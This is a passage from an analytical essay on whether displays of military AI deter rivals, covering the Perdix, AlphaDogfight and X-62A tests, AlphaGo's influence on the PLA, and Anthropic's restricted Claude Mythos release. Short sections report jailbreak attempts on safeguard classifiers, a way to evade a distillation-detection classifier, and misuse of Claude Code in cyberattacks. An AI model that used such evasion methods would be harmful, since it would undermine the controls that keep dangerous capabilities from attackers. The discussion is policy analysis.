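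Defence Secretary Ash Carter said that such innovation would "keep us a step ahead of our adversaries", but he did not name any action that adversaries should avoid. The Pentagon was already looking for companies that could build Perdix in batches of up to 1,000, so it saw the test as a step towards deployment.

The AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020 were more open, because DARPA streamed them live on YouTube. Eight teams, the smallest a four-person firm, had spent less than a year training AI agents to fly a simulated F-16 in dogfights, or close-range combat. The agent from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat the other seven. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

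The conditions favoured the AI. C4ISRNET's *AI algorithm defeats human fighter pilot in simulated dogfight* (2020) points out that it had perfect information about the fight, which no pilot has in a real one. Banger sat in a virtual cockpit with a fake control stick, and both sides could use only guns. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* adds that the AI respected the physical limits of an F-16 but not the Air Force's training rules, such as staying at least 500 feet from the other aircraft. Banger followed those rules out of habit, which the AI exploited.

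Five fights are also a small sample. If the fights had been independent, an agent with only a 55% chance of winning each one would still have won all five about one time in 20. They were not, because Banger was learning. He never hit the AI's aircraft, but he survived longer in each round, and nobody knows how he would have done after 20 fights.

DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said frankly, "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" (quoted in The Next Web, 2020). He wanted to earn the respect of fighter pilots and said he would consider the event a success if it convinced just a couple of them. A foreign government watching the stream saw an impressive result, but also heard Javorsek estimate that even a perfect system would take about ten years to get into a combat fighter.

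### The X-62A

DARPA next put AI agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). In September 2023 it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Pilots aboard the X-62A could take over if the software failed, but did not need to during the dogfights.

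The agents had learned to fight in billions of simulated engagements, which rewarded good moves and corrected bad ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they consistently beat human pilots in these engagements, but that the simulations had no rule against manoeuvres that would break the aircraft. Engineers added one before the real flights.

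Officials would not tell reporters the win-loss ratio from the real dogfights, citing "national security" reasons, according to Breaking Defense. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then ran the DARPA programme, told Defense One (2024) and other outlets that asking who won overlooked much of the team's work, because the main purpose was to show that AI agents could be tested safely in air combat. Yet in December 2023 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, had described a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft and said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It is unclear whether he meant simulated or real fights.

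A rival could infer that the United States can fly an AI agent in close combat without a collision, but not how well the agent fights. The rival would learn little from the Pentagon's silence about the results, because the Pentagon has ordinary reasons to classify combat data even when the results are good.

In May 2024 Kendall flew in the X-62A while it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). An official who flies in the aircraft takes a personal risk, which makes his endorsement more convincing than a press release. But the ride was evidence that the aircraft was safe, not that it would win a fight.

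Kendall said the programme's success had helped persuade him to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2024 the Air Force expected to field more than 1,000 of them over the next decade. The first two prototypes flew in 2025, so here too the United States went beyond a demonstration.

The 2026 tests removed one of the artificial conditions, simulated sensor data. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that AI on test aircraft had typically used simulated data because engineers like to isolate one problem at a time. Real data are noisy and incomplete. In April 2026 the X-62A carried an infrared sensor that tracks other aircraft by their heat, and AI agents used its data to intercept a live T-38 jet. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026)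 reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. The Air Force revealed them in August.

An intercept in these tests meant steering into a tactical position near the target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) does not report how many attempts failed or how hard the T-38 tried to escape. Even if none failed, an agent that succeeds only 90% of the time would have about a 6% chance of completing 27 intercepts in a row.

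The Air Force is also moving beyond a single research aircraft. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida began flying F-16s modified for a programme called VENOM, with pilots in the cockpit to monitor them (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

### Chinese swarms and the 2025 parade

China has also publicised drone swarms. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group announced that it had flown 119 fixed-wing drones together, up from 67 the year before. It had shown the 67-drone swarm before the Pentagon announced Perdix, so the Chinese work did not begin as a reply to that test. In 2020 a video from one of the group's institutes showed a truck launching small attack drones from a rack of tubes. Such footage shows how many drones flew, but not whether they coordinate among themselves or would keep working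 under jamming.

On 3 September 2025, China held a military parade in Beijing to mark 80 years since the end of the Second World War, with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un among the guests. The display included uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones, carried on trucks. Foreign analysts could study their size and shape, but the parade did not show whether the aircraft could fly or whether any of the drones could find a target, and some could have been mock-ups. The Soviet flypast of 1955, though misleading, at least proved that the bombers could fly.

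### Why software is hard to display

AI is a general-purpose technology, a point Lonergan takes from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, so a state can demonstrate only particular uses of it. A rival that watches an AI agent win a dogfight learns almost nothing about whether the same country's AI can find submarines or plan an air campaign. A general-purpose model that can also break into computer networks is even harder to judge from one demonstration.

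The hardware also looks the same whether the software is good or bad. Satellite images can show how many F-16s are at an air base but not which version of an AI agent is on board. During the X-62A tests, engineers changed the software overnight and flew the aircraft again the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. A missile demonstration stays informative for years because the missile changes slowly, but the owner of an AI agent may already have replaced the version it demonstrated with a better or worse one.

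An enemy will also adapt, as Banger began to do within five rounds. When the European Union used AI to help intercept people-smugglers in the Mediterranean, the smugglers sent out misleading mobile-phone data to confuse it (Wilner, Babb and Davis, 2021, *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence*). A study by the research organisation RAND also predicts that armies will respond to AI-aided searching with better deception, some of it planned by AI (summarised in Homeland Security News Wire, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*). A trial against a cooperative target cannot show how a system would cope with such tricks.

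Wilner and his co-authors at Carleton University in Canada interviewed dozens of specialists in several countries about AI and deterrence. Joe Burton, a security researcher in New Zealand, told them that nuclear deterrence worked "because we knew what a nuclear explosion looked like", and that an AI capability nobody can demonstrate will not deter much. But Richard Pinch, a former adviser at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned that revealing capabilities means "educating the adversary" about what to watch for. Anthony Finkelstein, then Britain's chief scientific adviser for national security, wanted adversaries to know that the systems exist without knowing how they work. Wilner and his colleagues concluded in 2021 that researchers had not yet developed an AI equivalent of an open nuclear or anti-satellite test, one that shows the capability without undermining it.

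Military AI poses the same choice between revealing and concealing that stealth aircraft did in the 1970s, and a hypothetical example shows how a limited display can be the better option. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI-controlled air defence works, and a 10% chance that the rival could counter it if it does. The rival would then put the chance of the defence stopping an attack at 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%.

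| What the owner reveals | Rival's belief that the defence works | Chance that the rival can counter it | Probability that the defence stops an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| A result, but no technical data | 70% | 15% | 60% |
| The result and how the system works | 95% | 50% | 48% |

In this example, full disclosure convinces the rival almost completely but deters it barely more than silence does. The right amount to reveal depends on how easily the rival can use the details. If the second figure in the last row were 20%, full disclosure would be the best choice, at 76%.

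A rival may also learn without any demonstration. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that adversaries can learn from the publicly released models on which the Pentagon's systems rely, without breaking into the systems themselves. If so, keeping a military test secret protects less than it would for a purpose-built weapon.

### What different displays reveal

How much a rival can infer depends largely on who controls the conditions.

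| Display | What a rival can infer | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Parade or edited video | The owner has the hardware, or a good model of it | Whether the software works, and how many attempts failed |
| Open trial with published rules | The system can do that task under those rules | Performance under conditions the owner did not choose |
| Exercise with foreign observers | Ordinary units can operate the system | Performance against an enemy that is really trying to win |
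| Combat | The force succeeded against that enemy | How much the AI contributed, and whether a stronger enemy could beat it |

Perdix belongs in the first row and AlphaDogfight in the second. The X-62A dogfights fall between them, because the Pentagon described the test but withheld the score. An exercise with observers would be more convincing if they could change the scenario without warning, but then they would also learn where the system fails.

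Using a weapon in combat removes the suspicion that its owner arranged the result. In June 2025 Ukraine, Israel and the United States each carried out a major operation and then published unusual detail about it. Spector (2025), in *Is Warfare Becoming More Performative?*, describes how Ukraine announced that it had launched 117 drones from commercial trucks in a coordinated attack on Russian bomber bases across five time zones. Israel revealed that it had placed autonomous systems inside Iran months before using them. Both countries revealed methods that their enemies will now look for. Spector, a US Navy officer, thinks the message was probably worth the loss of secrecy, partly because Ukraine's drone technology changes every few months anyway. This rapid change also limits what a rival can conclude about the next version.

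Spector expects such displays to lose their effect with repetition. American drone strikes attracted great attention in the early 2000s but were routine news by the 2010s. A state that relies on spectacle may therefore need something more dramatic each time.

In combat it is also hard to isolate what the AI did, so a foreign general staff would have trouble deciding whether to fear the software, the bombers or neither. During Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, through a military software platform called Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) takes the operation as proof that AI is now central to American warfighting. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) concludes from the same war that strategic air power failed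 again, even with help from AI. These views are compatible, since AI could make an air campaign faster without making Iran give in.

Observers face this problem even when deterrence works. Darek Saunders of the European Border and Coast Guard Agency told Wilner and colleagues that agencies do not publish their detection methods. Someone whose plan fails cannot know whether the cause was AI, good intelligence or bad luck, so they have no particular reason to fear the AI next time.

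### The case for testing in the open

Sacks (2023), a captain in the US Marine Corps Reserve, argues that the United States should nonetheless test autonomous weapons where China can see them. Sacks's article in a National Defense University journal, *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, describes a hypothetical naval blockade by armed drones. The defender has set the drones to attack any ship that comes within a certain distance and has tried to tell the approaching enemy this. The outcome depends on whether the drones reliably do as programmed and whether the enemy understands that they do.

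| | Enemy believes the drones are reliable | Enemy is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Drones are reliable | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| Drones are unreliable | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable outcome, because both sides know where the line is and what will happen if a ship crosses it. No frightened or hesitant officer has to make the decision. A bluff is stable only until the enemy starts to doubt it. In the brinkmanship case, neither side knows what the drones will do, and that uncertainty might scare the enemy off or start a war by accident.

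If a state has reliable drones, testing them openly moves it from single-side uncertainty to tripwire deterrence. Sacks adds that China would probably assume the United States was hiding something even better. Open tests also help the owner, which may not otherwise know whether its system is reliable.

The argument is persuasive about reliability, but its scope is limited because the drones in its example are already at sea and switched on. The demonstration makes the threat believable, but the deployed drones carry it out. If they were in a warehouse, the enemy could sail through before they arrived. A government that keeps such drones out of service to show restraint also keeps a human decision between the crossing and the response, and the tripwire works by removing that decision.

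Sacks's assumption about hidden reserves may also be wrong. A rival may assume that a displayed system is the best one available, or that its owner rigged the test, as the US Army once planned to do with its missile-defence interceptor. A neural network that performs well in 100 trials may also behave differently in a situation the trials didn't cover. Sacks acknowledges that even engineers struggle to predict this, so China could watch every test and still be unsure how the system would behave.

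### The Pentagon's strategy and "AI peacocking"

In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, published a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts it as the third of its kind in four years. The memo (Department of War, 2026) sets up seven leading projects. One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Project Grant, is supposed to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The unclassified text does not explain what that would involve.

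The strategy calls for demonstrations, but mainly as a management tool. Project leaders must show their progress to senior officials every month, and military users had to give a first demonstration within six months. The strategy emphasizes deployment. The memo orders the department to be able to field the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release and declares that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems may not do what their users intend. The memo gives rivals plenty of evidence that the United States is resolved to use AI, but it does not promise restraint.

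The Conversation's *The United States’ new military strategy is a case of ‘AI peacocking’* calls the strategy "loud public signalling of AI adoption and leadership" that hides unreliable systems. Its main evidence is a 2025 MIT study in which 95% of organisations got no return on their investment in generative AI. The study covered businesses, and AI models have improved greatly since then. The article also says the memo gives military AI to three million civilian Americans, but that figure covers the department's own civilian and military staff. Central Command's use of Claude against Iran is further evidence that the strategy was more than show.

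Other sources better support the complaint about reliability. The strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and an article in War on the Rocks discusses whether the Pentagon can evaluate AI systems before it deploys them. If the Pentagon skips tests to save time, it will have less proof to show a sceptical rival, and it may not know whether its systems work as well as it claims. In *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung see the publicity partly as a way to get more money from taxpayers. A rival that suspects a display is meant for Congress has good reason to discount it.

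### How the two sides have reacted

Like the Soviet officers who studied Assault Breaker, American officials and analysts have mostly taken the threat of Chinese military AI seriously and competed harder, calling for more military AI of their own. Chinese strategists write about "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is used throughout command, equipment and tactics. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, such concepts put pressure on American forces to adopt AI faster and so preserve their advantage. The January memo likewise describes military AI as a race.

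The Chinese reaction to American displays is harder to establish. Sacks cites the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which held that new technology and uncertainty in an adversary's assessments both strengthen deterrence. A Chinese officer who holds this view might see the Pentagon's refusal to disclose the X-62A's score as sensible deterrence. But PLA strategists also want to control how a conflict escalates, and weapons that neither side can predict make that harder. Sacks found little Chinese scholarship on how the United States would interpret China's use of military AI.

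These writings concern AI weapons in general and do not show whether any Chinese planner changed a decision because of Perdix, AlphaDogfight or the X-62A. Better evidence would be a Chinese exercise that copied the conditions of an American test, funding for a specific countermeasure, or an internal assessment like the Soviet papers that Podvig studied. The first two would show that China believed the demonstration, but only a record of China postponing or abandoning an operation would suggest that the demonstration had deterred it.

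## Claude Mythos and a company's decision to hold back

The Chinese military's most clearly recorded reaction to a Western AI display was to AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind to play the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. As recently as 2014, people in the field had expected such a win to take another decade. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's best player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Neither DeepMind nor Google, which owned it, meant the matches as a signal to any military.

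Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, reported that the first match led to high-level seminars in the PLA. Chinese officers took AlphaGo's skill at complex tactics as a sign that AI could help commanders make decisions in war. Some expected combat to become so fast that human decision-makers would be a liability. Kania observed that the PLA, which usually learns from other countries' wars, had this time been influenced by a game.

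In a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao measured the effect using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and a technique called synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparison cases that followed a similar path before it. Xiao found that AlphaGo led to a significant increase in the PLA's publications on military AI. According to a passage of the thesis quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint*, Chinese military researchers also treated the abilities of private firms "as an extension of state capabilities". They read the work of a London laboratory as evidence of American power because its owner was American.

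Publications show how much attention a subject gets, not what weapons exist. Interest in AI was also growing everywhere in 2016, and a comparison of this kind can only partly remove that trend. But Kania had reached a similar conclusion eight years earlier by following what Chinese officers said and wrote.

AlphaGo's link to Chinese national policy is looser. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017), which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Quartz reported that two unnamed professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan's ambitions. According to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, the two had helped to shape the plan.

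However, China's science minister had already promised a national AI plan in March 2017, two months before Ke Jie lost (Wilson Center, 2017). An earlier three-year plan from May 2016, translated in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, grew out of a policy campaign begun in 2015. AlphaGo probably strengthened a policy that China was already pursuing.

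The match therefore persuaded a foreign military but did not deter it. DeepMind had made no threat or demand, and the PLA responded by studying the technology more. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition, but this did little to reassure China because the same techniques could have other uses.

### What Anthropic showed in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, ten years after Lee Sedol's defeat, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with much more direct military uses than the system that beat him. Anthropic said that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

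Anthropic's declared purpose was defence, not coercion. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out a plan to let organisations that maintain important software find and fix its flaws before attackers get models of similar strength. Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined at the start, and more than 40 others got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

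Anthropic threatened nobody and asked nothing of any foreign government. But it named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of cyberattacks, and wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". It also said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with American officials. A foreign intelligence officer could read these statements as evidence of a state programme.

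The evidence of the model's ability was unusually easy to check. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it described a few that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it. Outsiders could compare this code before and after the repair, but nobody outside the Pentagon had access to the AI agents that flew the X-62A.

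For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the result matches. This eases the choice between revealing and concealing evidence, because the owner can commit to it immediately and let others check it when the details are no longer dangerous.

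A matching hash proves that Anthropic knew about the flaw on the day it published the string, but doesn't show whether the model found the flaw without human help or how many attempts failed. By the time a rival can verify a flaw, defenders have repaired it, so it no longer threatens anyone running the updated software. But the model can look for others. The clandestine capabilities Green and Long describe can lose their value after a single repair, while a system that keeps finding new weaknesses loses much less when its owner reveals a few.

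The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the claims and judged the model's cyber abilities a "step up" from those of other leading models, according to *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis on the American legal and policy site Just Security. According to the analysis, the greatest change was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Attackers had previously exploited only 5 to 6% of discovered flaws, partly because turning a flaw into a working attack took skilled operators a lot of time.

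### Reactions in China

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of their reactions in translation, describes the mood as grudging respect, with few people loudly doubting the company. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and the model is nicknamed "anti-China AI" because the company supports restrictions on technology exports. Many Chinese programmers use it anyway, which may be why the claims seemed plausible.

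The most worried reaction came from China-based analysts at IDC, a market research firm. They pointed out that Chinese companies use much of the same open-source software as everyone else but had no place in Project Glasswing. Chinese companies would therefore have to find flaws on their own and would stay exposed longer than Western companies, which would learn of the flaws and repair them first. The analysts also expected state-backed attacks on China to become more efficient and harder to detect as such models spread.

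Anthropic presented Glasswing as purely defensive, but the IDC analysts saw a growing disadvantage for China. This is a new form of the security dilemma. If two countries run the same software and only one can fix it early, that country becomes safer and the other becomes the easier target. Fixes to open-source software are public, which helps China too, but a published fix also shows attackers the flaw that remains in every copy without the update.

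Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, suggested that a company with a model like Claude Mythos need not sell access to everyone, because "collecting protection money makes money too". It also predicted that Chinese laboratories would fall behind if American companies stopped offering their best models to the public. An op-ed in its parent publication, GeekPark, defended Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as a way to warn defenders without arming attackers.

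These are the views of journalists, analysts and technologists, none of whom speaks for the Chinese government. They show that some informed people in China believed the display and felt threatened by it, but not that any official changed a plan. Just Security predicted that Mythos would make China race harder to catch up and give it more reason to negotiate with the United States about AI security. Neither reaction would be deterrence, although negotiation could lead to restraint on both sides.

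### Release, recall and release again

Anthropic widened access over the next two months, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Trump administration had reportedly resisted an earlier plan to add 70. On 2 June the administration also issued an executive order for federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

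On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

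The safeguards held up well in testing, though Anthropic did not describe them as perfect. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many kinds of requests, and found none. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for all customers. The Stimson Center writes that Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had told White House officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as an escalation in the American use of export controls.

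Anthropic obeyed the government's directive but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models on this basis would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

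The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, described as "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models and Anthropic restored access, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

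In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases future models, and to disclose malicious use. The department reserved the right to reimpose controls, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance important capabilities, and began working with other companies on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure, among other things, how much ability a jailbreak unlocks and how easily someone could turn it into a weapon (Quartz, 2026).

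In September Anthropic again released two versions, Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 6 October it replaced Glasswing membership with three levels of access that security teams could apply for. Mythos 5.2 followed in November on similar terms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists apply through separate programmes, and by default the company keeps records of their use for 30 days to look for misuse.

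### Who could make the threat

A company that wanted to deter a foreign state with a model like Mythos could prove that the model works, but it would have no right to attack anyone with it. American law generally forbids private firms to break into other people's computers, even in retaliation, while a government, which has that authority, may not have the model.

| | Anthropic | US government |
|---|---|---|
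| Showing the capability | Can publish results and let outsiders test the model | Depends on a company to supply the model |
| Threatening to use it | Has no authority to do so | Has the authority and its own cyber forces |
| Holding it back | Can refuse customers, including the Pentagon | Can block sales, but not the work of foreign laboratories |
| Reassuring a rival | Cannot make promises for the government | Can make promises, which a rival may doubt |

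A rival may not distinguish between an American company and the American government. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo as evidence about the United States, although DeepMind had no role in American defence. They would have much better grounds for treating Anthropic's work that way. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million, and US Central Command used Claude in the 2026 war against Iran. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that foreign governments might wrongly believe that the American state and AI companies are closely linked.

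The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how wrong such a belief could be. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", and President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. When Anthropic announced Mythos a few weeks later, the government was formally boycotting the company that had built the country's most impressive cyber capability. Several agencies worked around the ban to test the model's defensive uses.

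Doubts about access weaken a threat considerably. In the worked example at the start, deterrence required more than 80% confidence. A rival that is 95% sure Mythos works and 90% sure Washington would use it in a crisis must also be about 94% sure Washington could get the model in time, since 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.94 is about 0.8. A public quarrel between the government and the supplier makes that confidence harder to justify.

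But a rival could also read the quarrel as a sign of how much the Pentagon wanted the technology. The June directive gave a similar impression, because the government accepted considerable commercial disruption to keep foreigners away from the model. Neither event is clear evidence of the government's intentions, and the Stimson Center notes suspicions that the directive was partly meant to discipline a company that had defied the administration.

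Anthropic's refusals offer little assurance either. They might comfort a rival that fears autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon has other suppliers, and a company can change its terms or give in to pressure. Assurance about what the United States will do with AI has to come from the government, which would need to make commitments that outsiders can check.

If Project Glasswing deters anyone, it probably does so by denial. An attacker who expects banks and power companies to have repaired their software has less to gain from trying to break in. That effect comes from giving defenders the model rather than leaving it unused. Mythos was therefore never a pure case of demonstration without deployment, because about 50 organisations could use it from the first day.

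### How long holding back lasted

Anthropic kept the general abilities of a Mythos-class model from the public for nine weeks. It was still restricting the most dangerous cyber abilities in November, seven months after the announcement, but by then it was far from the only company that had them.

OpenAI set up a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave its models to selected defenders first. In November Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a test of cyberattack skills. GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, almost the same as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 from September (61.7%), while Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. The comparison is rough because the two companies' models attempted different tasks, but it suggests Anthropic was ahead by months at most.

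The same abilities also appeared in Anthropic's lower-tier models. Claude Opus 5.5, which is one tier below Mythos and was available by October, scored 67.6% on that test with its safeguards off, better than Mythos 5.1. A company that wants to withhold a certain level of ability therefore has to restrict more models every few months. Its competitors may not do the same, which is one argument for limits that several companies adopt together.

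Distillation makes withholding even harder. A laboratory sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own cheaper model to produce similar ones. The cheaper model can gain much of the stronger model's ability without the laboratory paying to discover how to create it. Anthropic says it has caught people who train competing models in authoritarian countries attempting this on a large scale. Just Security partly credits distillation for how quickly Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models.

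A model that only a small group can query is hard to distil, because rivals cannot collect its answers to train their own models. A demonstration without deployment shows rivals that the ability is possible, as happened with stealth aircraft, but gives them less to copy than a release would. Founder Park's prediction that Chinese laboratories would fall behind rests on this point.

Releasing Fable 5 made it possible again to copy the model's abilities through distillation, so Anthropic added a classifier to detect such attempts. At first it passed suspicious requests to the weaker model without telling the user. AI researchers protested that this misled people and hampered open research. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release. The change probably made the safeguard easier to evade, since a copier who knows which answers came from the weaker model can discard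 them.

Access controls can also fail in simpler ways. At least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors within weeks of the announcement. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, and that only a handful of the attacks had succeeded.

Restricting a model can matter only until an equally capable open model, which anyone can download and run, becomes available. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher cited by the Stimson Center, estimates that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Its users could remove any safeguards, and no company could switch it off.

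Many attackers may not need a model as capable as Mythos. They could combine automated tools with existing cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to other models. The Chinese group that used Claude Code in 2025 got into a few organisations with fairly unsophisticated hacking tools, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Holding back the strongest model can do little to stop attackers like these.

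The restriction could still be worthwhile if defenders used the time well. Suppose that a model reveals a large number of flaws, that no new ones appear, and that defenders fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month. These invented rates show how much would be left when other people get a similar model:

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Left after 2 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 9 months |
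|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 74% | 63% |
| 10% | 81% | 53% | 39% |
| 25% | 56% | 18% | 8% |

A nine-month head start removes most of the danger for an organisation that works quickly, but a slow one would still have nearly two-thirds of its flaws. Just Security notes that organisations have often taken weeks or months to install an available patch. Some schools, hospitals and utilities run systems so old that nobody produces patches for them. Attackers can choose to target slow organisations, so any deterrence by denial that Glasswing achieves will be very uneven.

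### Marketing and concentrated power

Some critics thought Anthropic was withholding the model as a way to sell it. Cyber Zen Heart, a Chinese technology commentator translated by ChinaTalk, suggested that calling a model too strong to make public also supports high prices, and linked this to the company's expected stock market listing. Anthropic did apply for a listing a few months later. It clearly benefits if customers and investors believe it makes the most powerful models.

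Anthropic may also have given up less than it appeared to by withholding the model. The company was short of computing capacity, and when it released Fable 5, it planned to remove that model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks because it was not sure it could meet demand. A company that cannot serve everyone gives up less by serving only a few, so rivals who know about the shortage will treat the restriction as a weaker signal of sincerity.

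The accusation of marketing is a good reason to discount how Anthropic described the model, but it explains the evidence poorly, because a company can also profit from a true claim. Maintainers repaired real flaws, a government institute tested the model, and Anthropic's competitors Google and Microsoft joined the project. If Anthropic's aim was to keep prices high, it soon abandoned it. Mythos Preview cost participants $25 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) once the free credits ran out, Mythos 5 cost $10 two months later, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8.

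The objection that withholding concentrates power is harder to answer. The Stimson Center argues that restricted releases and export controls leave a few companies and American agencies deciding who may use the most capable AI. It also argues that these restrictions draw attention away from making computer systems more resilient, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the main American civilian cybersecurity agency for 2027. Other countries learned in June that Washington could cut off their access overnight, which gives them a reason to choose Chinese models. European governments were already asking why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

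Anthropic argues that releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have helped attackers before defenders could prepare. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, and objects mainly to restriction as a lasting policy. Anthropic also moved towards what its critics wanted by releasing Fable 5 to the public and letting more security teams apply for the full capability. In April it suggested that an independent body including companies and governments might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but in November it was still vetting applicants through its own programmes.

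## Experiments on whether threats and displays are believed

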